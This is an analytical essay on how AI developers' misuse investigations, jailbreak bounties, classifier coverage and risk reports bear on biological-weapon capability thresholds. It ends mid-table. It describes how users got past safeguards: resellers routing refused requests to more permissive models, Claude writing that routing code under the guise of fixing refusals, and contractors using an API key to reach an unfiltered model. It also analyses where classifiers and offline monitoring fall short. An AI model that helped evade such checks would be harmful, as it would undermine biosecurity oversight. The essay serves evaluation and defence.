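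Google's threshold only partly solves this, because ordinary cases provide no evidence about whether a model has reached it. Scams may be more useful evidence than propaganda. In a romance scam that OpenAI called "Date Bait", a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist talked to Indonesian men, and workers using ChatGPT later pressed them for money. The scammers tracked each victim and each team's performance. If investigators could recover how many men paid after talking to an automated persona and how many paid after talking to a person, they could directly, though roughly, compare how well the two change behaviour.

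A company could also set a trigger for further testing without setting a full capability threshold. For example, OpenAI could commit to running new persuasion tests whenever investigators confirmed that conversations with a model had led several people to hand over money, reveal secrets or change how they planned to vote. The No Bell operation would not meet that condition, despite its Category Four score. The impersonation of the Iranian activist might meet it if investigators could establish what his contacts did after the conversations.

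## Five investigations of biological research on Claude

Developers that set capability thresholds usually set one for biological weapons, so a preparedness team can compare evidence of biological misuse with a threshold, which it often can't do with evidence of propaganda. In September 2026, Anthropic published five investigations of scientists who had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had publicly shared such evidence before.

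Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. It describes them as working scientists and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

### What the scientists did

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to modify chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, so that it would spread more easily and evade immunity. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. It can help people develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

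That combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange linked to the application. The investigation identified a reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same chikungunya project, which described the changes to the virus in more reassuring terms. It also wrote much of the code that the platform used to send biology questions to more permissive models. The developer had presented this work to Claude as a fix for unnecessary refusals.

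In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease outside the lungs and airways. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently from person to person.

The third case concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses. A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The applicants proposed to identify genes that disable an immune defence, and to confirm that deleting one of them weakened the virus in mice.

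The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides (small proteins) and software that designed improved versions, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs. The atlas also included starting points for molecules that paralyse. Another researcher redesigned several toxins by computer for a national research programme. The second researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague.

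| Case | How it surfaced | Model | Did the classifier block it? | Help from Claude | Ban reason | Anthropic's judgement of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Classifier hit on a grant request | Not stated | Yes at first, but later editing got through | Editing of research documents | Not stated | None for this case |
| Avian influenza | Not stated | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | No, on these less protected models | Study design, data analysis, choice of experiments, editing | Not stated | Limited, mainly clerical |
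| Orthopoxviruses | Not stated | Opus 5 | No | A complete grant application | Not stated | None for this case |
| Venom peptides | Not stated | Not stated | Largely not | A toxin atlas and design software | Evading the regional block | None for this case |
| Redesigned toxins | Not stated | Not stated | Largely not | Computational redesign and progress reports | Supported Region Policy | None for this case |

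### Uplift from old and new models

The table gives a judgement of uplift for only one case, which involved some of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic examined the bird-flu conversations in detail and estimated that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design. Designing a study isn't usually clerical work, so outsiders would need to see examples to accept the label. The estimate is still plausible, because Anthropic's tests had already suggested that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 couldn't do expert-level biology. But if the investigators relied on those tests when they judged the conversations, a preparedness team can't treat their judgement as independent evidence.

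Anthropic also says that its classifiers forced the researcher onto weaker models. If true, this would be useful evidence that a safeguard had worked. A log of blocked requests on a stronger model would support the claim, but Anthropic doesn't describe any such requests. The researcher may have tried stronger models and given up, or may have chosen cheap ones from the start.

The orthopoxvirus case matters more for judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic says that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about today's models. Opus 5 is much newer than those two, and Anthropic has not published a judgement of how much it helped the applicants.

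Virologists could have graded the Opus 5 application without knowing its origin, alongside applications that similar groups had written unaided. The time saved would be a poor measure by itself, because if drafting normally takes four weeks of a two-year project, finishing the draft in an hour shortens the project by only about 4%. A sound hypothesis that specialists had missed would be much stronger evidence, especially for Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns what a well-resourced team could do without one of the world's leading experts.

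### How a ban reason can hide the research

Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, so anyone counting bans for biological weapons would miss both cases. Both bans would be in the same category as bans on people who used Claude from an unsupported country to practise English or fix a website.

The regional rule was probably easier to apply. Evidence of a user's location can be enough to enforce it, whereas a ban for weapons development requires a judgement about research that the scientist describes as a search for medicines. Enforcing either rule ends the user's access, so the person closing the account has little reason to make the harder judgement.

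A developer can record more than one reason for a ban. In the same report, Anthropic says it cited both the regional policy and the Usage Policy when it banned an account used to design an anti-torpedo system. An analyst could find that account by searching for either violation.

But a second ban reason might have been wrong in the toxin cases. Research into new painkillers is legitimate, and Anthropic doesn't say that either project broke the Usage Policy. A scientist who did the same work from a supported country might not have been banned, so this research may be on record only because of where the researchers were.

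A better solution would be a separate field where investigators record the most dangerous work on an account, whether or not it broke a rule. For the venom case, they could write "design of new toxins, therapeutic aim stated, paralytic targets included". This would preserve the finding without accusing the researcher of making a weapon.

Enforcement data would lose information about the orthopoxvirus case in a different way. The reseller's customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, all through a single account. One ban would cover every customer, and "reselling" would be an accurate but unhelpful label for the hour of messages that a preparedness team would want to read.

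Details also disappeared when other people retold the cases. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote that the company had "blocked five concerning chats", although most of the work in four cases went ahead before Anthropic closed the accounts. Gounder also described the orthopoxvirus proposal as an attempt to make viruses better at evading immune defences, but Anthropic reported that the applicants planned to delete a gene and confirm that the virus became weaker. A database built from summaries like this could record the opposite of what a project proposed.

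### A classifier for novices and known weapons

Anthropic designed the classifier in these cases to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. It described the protections it introduced with Opus 4 in 2025 as "narrowly focused" on certain weapons-related tasks. This scope reflects a threat model in which a novice wants to copy an existing weapon but lacks the knowledge. A narrow classifier can focus on that knowledge while interrupting relatively few legitimate scientists.

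The venom and toxin researchers didn't fit that threat model because they were experts working on new compounds, using methods that could produce either a medicine or a poison. The classifier therefore let most of their work through, as Anthropic intended. The orthopoxvirus application also got through, because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. But knowing which of the virus's genes disable an immune defence is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability.

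An absence of classifier hits would consequently say almost nothing about how much of this work was happening. If a classifier flags each project with probability *d*, independently of the others, then for *n* projects:

*chance of no hits = (1 − d)ⁿ*

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of projects on known weapons but only 2% of projects on new toxins. If ten groups were designing new toxins, the chance of no hits would be 82%, compared with 100% if nobody was. These probabilities are so close that finding no hits would barely change an analyst's estimate of whether the ten groups existed. For ten projects on known weapons, the chance of no hits would be one in ten billion, so finding none would be meaningful evidence against the existence of those projects, at least if the users weren't hiding from the classifier.

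A preparedness team could easily make this mistake if it received a table with a row for "biology" and a count of hits. To avoid it, the team would need to know which agents, tasks and users the classifier was meant to cover, and how often it flagged test conversations outside that scope.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a much broader classifier for the company's newer Fable 5 model. At launch, it blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in testing. A drop that large in the number of hits would therefore reflect only the rule change. The classifier still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it would probably have flagged much of the work in all five cases, along with a lot of harmless research.

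When this classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 5, the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application. Anthropic says that Opus 5 has less biological ability and can't help a malicious user as much, but the user may still get a useful answer. A record of the safeguard's effect would therefore need to include Opus 5's response as well as the block.

### Searching by institution

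An investigator can look for research outside a classifier's scope by starting with the institutions where users work. Anthropic did this in its 30-day review of use linked to hostile states' institutions. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science, but it said some had notable dual-use potential.

Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't say how many projects were in the dual-use group. Three would give a very different impression from 15. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 or so projects as having "potentially concerning activity" and left out that most were ordinary science.

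The sweep can't show how common dangerous research is on Claude, because it covered only activity that Anthropic could connect to certain institutions. It would also have missed the content of conversations that the company didn't retain. But it could help measure what the classifier misses, which a table of hits can't do. If biologists judged that ten of the 35 efforts needed a closer look and the classifier had flagged two of those, Anthropic would know that the classifier had missed eight.

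### Anthropic's conclusion

Anthropic concludes from the cases that state actors of concern are associated with significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls to use Claude in that work, often knowing that the research is dual use. It doesn't treat the cases as evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude".

The evidence for covert access is strong. Users in all five cases got around the regional block, and the operator of the chikungunya platform quickly returned after a ban. The evidence for interest in Claude is also good, since scientists exchanged thousands of messages with it, which they wouldn't have done if they found it useless.

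Covert access is much weaker evidence of why the scientists wanted the help. Anyone in an unsupported country has to evade the block to use Claude, whether they are making a vaccine or a weapon. Other forms of concealment are more informative. The toxin researcher asked for vague descriptions in official reports, and the chikungunya platform sent refused requests elsewhere. Both could still be innocent, because a research programme may have confidentiality rules and ordinary virologists also dislike refusals.

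"State actors" is also a broad term for scientists with public grants. Governments fund much of the world's biology, and a state-supported laboratory may have no connection to its country's military. Anthropic's evidence is stronger where it identified a specific military institute, as in the chikungunya case, than where it identified only a national research programme.

In the bird-flu case, Anthropic claims somewhat more than its evidence supports. It says that the research plan was at a very early stage, but also treats the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes that develop materials for making more dangerous pathogens. It inferred from the labels on genome-sequencing data that the researcher's group probably had physical access to virus samples, but this does not show that the group had begun to alter them.

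The reassuring part of Anthropic's conclusion is also limited, because the chikungunya platform hid conversations from the company and sent refused requests to another model. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't identify that model. Anthropic can estimate how much Claude helped in the conversations it saw, but judging how dangerous the project was would require including the help it couldn't see.

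Reading every conversation might still not reveal a project's purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist could therefore describe a vaccine project honestly and still be contributing to a weapon. This also makes suspicion very hard to disprove without evidence from outside the chat, since an innocent conversation would look the same whether or not the project served a weapons programme.

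### How biosecurity experts responded

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody should infer a covert weapons programme from these cases alone. He pointed out that the pathogens Anthropic described already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, and that studying them therefore isn't suspicious in itself. The US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops, so a military connection doesn't establish an offensive purpose. He accepted that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but said scientists might simply want the best tools for their careers.

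Another expert in AI and biosecurity, whom Gounder didn't name, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help that colleagues in the United States and Europe already get. According to NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic said it had found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use Claude for a nefarious purpose.

Koblentz would judge a project by the researcher's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, its funding and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Investigators could add these details to a case file. Anthropic may have some of them, but outside experts can't make the assessment themselves because the company withheld the names. It has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing them could expose an innocent scientist to harm. It could instead show the full files to a small group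 of independent specialists and publish how often they agreed with its judgements.

Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was more supportive. He credited Anthropic with finding and disclosing the activity, but objected that these efforts were voluntary. He said no US government policy requires developers to assess advanced models for biological risks at the level of national security. He told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks.

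Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation. Of these, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. They saw the main danger as AI helping less-skilled people and states. This supports Anthropic's original focus on novices, but the five cases provide little evidence about novices because the users were already scientists.

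### The case for vetted access

Anthropic uses the cases to argue that classifiers can't be the only safeguard for advanced biology. A classifier works from text, and the text of a legitimate toxin study can look the same as that of a harmful one. Blocking both loses the medical benefit, while allowing both may help someone make a weapon. Anthropic therefore wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities through trusted access programmes, in which it verifies users and their institutions, and to retain enough data to detect later misuse.

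Anthropic already runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Life scientists can apply through the program for advanced capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Before the five cases came out, the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, had called for a similar arrangement in which developers would restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users (The Star, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026).

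Restrictions like these also have critics. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (June 2026), an anonymous biologist argued that an imagined catastrophe doesn't justify regulation without empirical evidence. The biologist also said that Chinese models would make such rules pointless, apart from delaying access to the latest capabilities by less than a year. Anthropic's cases partly meet the demand for evidence. They show scientists using AI models for dual-use work, but not that the work caused harm. The chikungunya platform's use of more permissive models supports the objection that determined users can switch to other models, although a less capable model might help them less.

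Vetted access wouldn't have prevented all five cases by itself. The bird-flu researcher used weak models, and the orthopoxvirus applicants used Opus 5 through a reseller. Anthropic would also have had to restrict what those models could do for unverified users and make it harder for banned operators to return with new identities. Even with verification, a qualified scientist may pass every check without knowing what the research is ultimately for.

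An application would, however, produce much better records, because it could list the user's training, employer, funder and planned research before the first conversation. A preparedness team could then compare what the model supplied with what a user of known skill could already do. In the orthopoxvirus case, the team could have asked the applicants' earlier collaborators how long previous proposals took and which parts needed outside help.

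## How operational data entered Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Anthropic described the five scientists in a threat-intelligence report, but it uses its risk reports to judge how much its models add to the danger of biological weapons. The first, the February *Risk Report* (2026), focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Another *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers events up to 15 July. Both treat known weapons and novel weapons as separate threat models.

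Anthropic argues that its best models may be able to give a novice dangerous help with known weapons, but that its safeguards make this unlikely. Most of the evidence about the models comes from tests, while much of the evidence about the safeguards comes from operational data, meaning what the company learns from running its service. The February report contains very little about what users had tried to do.

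### The weapons planning trial

The most direct evidence of capability in the February report comes from a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. The other participants had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

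The control group scored 25%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times the control group's score as the level that would indicate a need for stronger safeguards.

With a control score of 25%, the threshold is 70%. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way for Opus 4, so the model's ratio could be from about 2.0 to 3.0. The trial therefore can't show whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold. Sonnet 4 was clearly below it, even with a margin of 11 points.

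The ratio compares the quality of plans rather than the chance of carrying them out. Every participant who used Opus 4 made at least one critical error, so probably none of the plans would have worked as written. A novice with a much better plan may still have almost no chance of success. In his commentary on the August report, thezvi writes that he expects AI to speed up nearly all intellectual work, so a modest ratio worries him less than evidence that people can do something they previously couldn't do at all.

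Other tests gave clearer results. The two virology tasks in the table required a model to work through how to acquire a pathogen, including laboratory protocols.

| Test | Model with basic safeguards | Model with stronger safeguards | Level set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning trial | 1.70 times the control score (Sonnet 4) | 2.53 times (Opus 4) | 2.8 times |
| Virology task 1 | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.8 |
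| Virology task 2 | 0.635 (Sonnet 4) | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images (experts score 22.1%) | 39.7% (Sonnet 3.7) | 48.3% (Opus 4.6) | None |

### Why Opus 4 got stronger safeguards

Anthropic calls its basic safeguards ASL-2 and its stronger ones ASL-3. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model needed them. Specialists from Deloitte had found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, although the model's errors would still have stopped many people from succeeding.

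The trial threshold was therefore only one piece of evidence. Anthropic could rule out the need for stronger safeguards for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, so it applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution. This caution is sensible when unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some biologists but missing ones could contribute to a pandemic.

The rule also reduced the need for further trials. Anthropic now gives ASL-3 safeguards to every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, and it reserves the expensive planning trial for weaker models. It never ran the trial on Opus 4.6, so the February report uses the result for Opus 4. That result provides little evidence of how much more the newer model could help a novice.

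Anthropic says it remains uncertain because it doesn't know enough about likely attackers and their skills, experts disagree about how much practical laboratory experience matters, and the tests use safer substitutes for the real tasks.

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. In one trial, PhD-level biologists wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols averaged 5.6 critical errors, and Anthropic considered 1.8 or more enough to rule out serious concern. But the model scored 0.60 on questions about engineering harmless organisms in creative ways, compared with 0.14 for biologists with PhDs. Anthropic rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

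### Hunting for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many dangerous questions without making the answers much worse. It expects a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of limited use.

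Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants try to get useful answers to eight harmful biological questions, and an average of more than 100 have been active each month since May 2025. It also hires vendors to search the public and hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks, markets that sell them, and stolen API keys. The risk report calls this work "threat intelligence", although it differs greatly from the account investigations that uncovered the five biological cases.

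In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months. Its bug bounty and outside testers had found others that were not public, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped.

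Even at the predicted rate, a patient attacker could have enough time. Suppose a novice needs 12 sessions of help and can wait for a jailbreak to become available before each one. If the jailbreak works on random days, the average wait would be five to ten days per session, or 60 to 120 days in total, which would fit within a project lasting several months. Anthropic's case therefore also depends on its claims that jailbreaks usually make the model's answers worse and that it would notice if they became much more common. It describes the testing behind the first claim as limited.

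Finding no public jailbreaks is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic acknowledges that its vendors may have found none in private forums because they failed to get into the right ones. thezvi notes that, according to the August report, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other methods do. Anthropic could check how many of the institute's discoveries its own searches had missed to help estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered.

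### The decision to de-emphasise offline monitoring

A classifier that blocks messages has to work quickly and use little compute, because a user is waiting for an answer. Offline monitoring analyses conversations afterwards, so it can use slower and more accurate methods. In 2025, Anthropic expected that offline monitoring could identify jailbreaks in real use and measure how often people discovered them. In February 2026, it reported that it had de-emphasised offline monitoring because the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize".

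This decision may have been reasonable for the engineers who maintain the classifiers. A jailbreak from the bug bounty comes with a working example, which they can use to fix the weakness and test again. Offline monitoring may produce thousands of ambiguous biology conversations, most of them innocent.

But conversations can be informative even if they don't reveal a fault that engineers can fix. A random sample of flagged conversations could show what share came from novices, which steps they asked about and whether Claude's answers helped. Anthropic had named attackers' skill levels as a major uncertainty, so this information would have been useful in a risk report.

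### Whether operational data said anything about capability

For known weapons, the February report used operational data almost entirely as evidence about safeguards. The public version of that chapter cites no observed case of biological misuse, although Anthropic redacted several passages. The bug bounty and jailbreak searches tested whether someone could get past the classifiers, while the planning trial and virology tests assessed what they would gain by doing so.

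This division follows from Anthropic's argument. The company was highly uncertain whether its ASL-3 models already met the threshold for known weapons, but concluded that they might and that its safeguards were strong enough if they did. More evidence of dangerous capability would barely change that conclusion, but a serious flaw in the safeguards could overturn it.

The observation that jailbreaks often make answers worse is a partial exception. It describes the capability available to an attacker who gets past the safeguards, which may be lower than the capability Anthropic measures with the safeguards removed. A preparedness team could test this by repeating the planning trial with participants who must use real jailbreaks.

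Anthropic does use everyday experience as evidence about its models when it assesses other risks. In its February chapter on sabotage by AI, the assessment of current capabilities and behaviour begins with how the company uses Claude Opus 4.6 internally. The chapter on novel weapons has a heading that includes "model usage", but Anthropic says beneath it that it currently focuses on capabilities.

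### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The August report disclosed a failure that searches for jailbreaks could not have found. To help train and test its models, Anthropic pays contractors through outside vendors to chat with them and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological classifiers did not run on these human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

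The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious messages for review. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Many vendors' background checks could not have stopped even the relatively unsophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons, and Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

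The February report had listed a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, a few hundred other exempt users, and a separate government service. Anthropic had unknowingly given unrestricted access to nearly five times as many contractors as there were exempt users outside the government service.

In February, Anthropic had also written that it would treat any period when its classifiers failed and harmful requests got answers as worse than a period with a universal jailbreak. By that standard, the contractors had something at least as useful as a jailbreak every day for 11 months, compared with the predicted one day in five to ten. The estimate was about public jailbreaks, so the gap doesn't disprove it, but does show that an attacker might not have needed a jailbreak.

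Anthropic already had a test that might have revealed the problem. It regularly sent identical prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google cloud platforms to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. These tests evidently did not include the human feedback platforms. Adding them would have taken very little work, since a single prompt that the classifiers should have blocked would have exposed the fault.

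The Next Web reports a second failure, which came to light in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Neither incident involved a jailbreak, which supports thezvi's view that people may be more likely to bypass the classifiers entirely than to jailbreak them.

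### What "no evidence of misuse" means

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had written during the 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from other contractor work.

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly concerning misuse but did find a handful of conversations with potential dual use. Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, shortened this to "no evidence of misuse", which leaves out the dual-use conversations.

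The review is much better than having no logs, but it could have missed an attacker working as a red-teamer, a job Anthropic had identified as a possible route to access. Such an attacker could have asked dangerous questions as part of the assigned work, and the review would then have classified the conversations as red-teaming. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts classified this way. If 35 of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would still have missed them all about one time in 20. Even reading all 378 might not have helped, because an honest tester and an attacker could ask the same question.

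The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could have estimated this from its own data, because the platforms contained many conversations in which red-teamers had asked for harmful biological content. The absence of other worrying cases would be fairly reassuring if Sonnet 5 had flagged 95% of those conversations, but weak evidence if it had flagged 40%. The Next Web doesn't report what share it flagged.

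Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This reasoning again assumes that an attacker needs sustained help. But a contractor with open-ended access could have spread a long project over many short conversations. To rule this out, the company would need to examine each person's conversations together.

"No evidence of misuse" therefore means that Anthropic found no obvious attempt in the conversations its staff read. This is almost no evidence about the models' capabilities. If nobody tried to make a weapon, 133 million exchanges would look equally harmless whether the model was weak or extremely capable.

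### How the rating changed

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, it concluded that the risk in February had actually been low, one step higher. It explained that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low as of August.

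The discovery affected the rating mainly because it made other unknown gaps seem more likely. This is a good use of operational data, because taking 11 months to find a fault is evidence about how well a company detects faults, even if nobody exploited this one. As in February, the evidence concerned safeguards, and the rating changed without any new finding about what the February models could do.

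thezvi doesn't think Anthropic strictly defines the difference between "very low" and "low", so readers can't tell how much the revision changed the estimated probability. A numerical range for each rating would let outsiders judge whether the response to the gap was proportionate.

### The biological cases and the August report

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, about two months before the August report's coverage date. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) dates Anthropic's public disclosure of the case to 10 September, which was 27 days after the risk report came out.

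Neither The Next Web nor thezvi mentions the chikungunya case or the other four when discussing the August report's biological chapter, although both describe that chapter's contractor incidents. If the report did omit the chikungunya case, Anthropic may have wanted to finish its investigation or avoid alerting the people involved. Its policy doesn't explicitly require risk reports to include misuse cases, but it does require them to cover the effectiveness of safeguards and anything else material to the analysis. The policy also lets Anthropic redact sensitive details, so Anthropic could probably have included a sentence about an ongoing investigation into a military research institute.

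Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so evidence from some of the other cases may also have been available. All five cases are relevant to assumptions in the February report, whether or not Anthropic used them in August.

One assumption was that models with only basic safeguards add little catastrophic risk, even when an attacker has full access to them. The bird-flu researcher used two such models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that they gave mostly clerical help, which supports the assumption. However, if classifiers push serious users towards weaker models, those models will attract more concerning work than their capabilities alone would suggest, and Anthropic may need to monitor them more closely.

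Anthropic also assumed that attackers need help over a long period. The bird-flu researcher's thousands of messages over several weeks fit this assumption, but Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour. thezvi argues that someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. A case file could help settle this disagreement if it recorded which answer, if any, allowed a stalled project to continue.

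The February report considered it unlikely that someone could get significant help by asking about apparently harmless topics, because Anthropic had designed its classifiers to limit this. The orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin projects show that a lot of dual-use work could get past the classifiers. These cases don't directly contradict the report's assumption, which concerned novices making known weapons, because the users were experts. They are a bigger problem for the chapter on novel weapons, which in February listed only one safeguard, continued monitoring of the models' capabilities.

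### Observed cases as evidence of attempts

Cases like these could also affect how likely Anthropic thinks it is that anyone will try to make a novel weapon. thezvi describes an estimate in the August report that has three steps:

*risk per actor = P(attempt) × P(success) × P(use)*

Anthropic puts the chance that each potential actor attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per actor. The overall estimates that thezvi quotes, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times higher at both ends, which would fit an assumption of about ten actors.

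If investigations found 20 credible actors instead of 10, the estimated risk would double, even if the models had not changed. Analysts would need to count only actors with a credible link to a weapons programme. thezvi questions all three steps and objects most strongly to the last, because he thinks a finished weapon is much more likely to be released, especially by accident, than Anthropic estimates.

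### The meaning of "capability or usage threshold"

Both the February report and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy list thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* refers to "capability and usage thresholds". In practice, "usage" has little to do with how often people misuse a model, although the policy might seem to allow misuse data to trigger a threshold directly.

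The word fits the threshold for misaligned AI best. A model reaches that threshold partly because organisations rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive systems, so the same model could be below the threshold if nobody used it that way. Both weapons thresholds depend only on what a model can do. Even a thousand attempts to make a weapon would not put a model over either one unless they showed that it had the required ability.

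A model can reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if Anthropic observes that AI progress has doubled in speed and that automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic could add a similar condition for weapons based on a real-world outcome, such as a confirmed case in which a novice completed a critical step with Claude after failing without it.

### A higher bar for novel weapons

The threshold for known weapons kept the same wording between February and July 2026 and still applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

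Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons much more. The earlier version also covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant actors. Under the new version, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, the lack of which currently prevents them from developing such weapons. Anthropic now describes the kind of team it means, one with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities. The model would have to enable this team to complete the whole process from design to release, and the weapon would need the potential to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

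According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded in August that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the earlier wording, the same finding could have been enough to conclude that the models had crossed the threshold.

The earlier threshold was vague, which is a good argument for the new wording. Almost any capable research assistant could "significantly help" a biologist, so the old threshold might have covered ordinary improvements in productivity. The new one gives testers a much clearer question. But thezvi worries that it covers only one route to danger. He also argues that companies should need very strong reasons to relax a threshold when a model is close to reaching it, since thresholds are set in advance to limit the temptation to reconsider.

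The new wording also makes enforcement data harder to use. An investigator might show that Claude significantly helped a skilled team by finding a flaw in an experiment or suggesting a successful approach. But showing that Claude could replace a leading specialist throughout the project would require evidence about design, testing, production and release. The orthopoxvirus case covers only a grant application. A case that covered every stage would probably involve a finished weapon, so Anthropic will have to rely on tests to recognise this threshold in time.

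## Risk models that take incident data as an input

In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the danger of novel weapons by multiplying three probabilities. Several research groups want developers to make such calculations routinely, and most of these proposals express the result as expected harm, the average damage per year. Outsiders could then compare two companies' thresholds in dollars or deaths, even if the companies worded them differently. Incident records would also have a defined place in the calculation.

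### The equation and its four terms

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) splits the risk of misuse into four factors. The paper comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

*expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × P(success) × harm per success*

The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with AI (marked 1) and without it (marked 0):

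*added harm = (A₁ × n₁ × p₁ × h₁) − (A₀ × n₀ × p₀ × h₀)*

Here *A* is the number of actors, *n* is how many attempts each makes per year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. AI can increase any of the four.

An attacker often has to complete several steps, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. If an attack has four steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 6% chance. An AI model that made one step certain would only double that.

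| Term | What enforcement data can supply | What has to come from trials, experts or other records |
|---|---|---|
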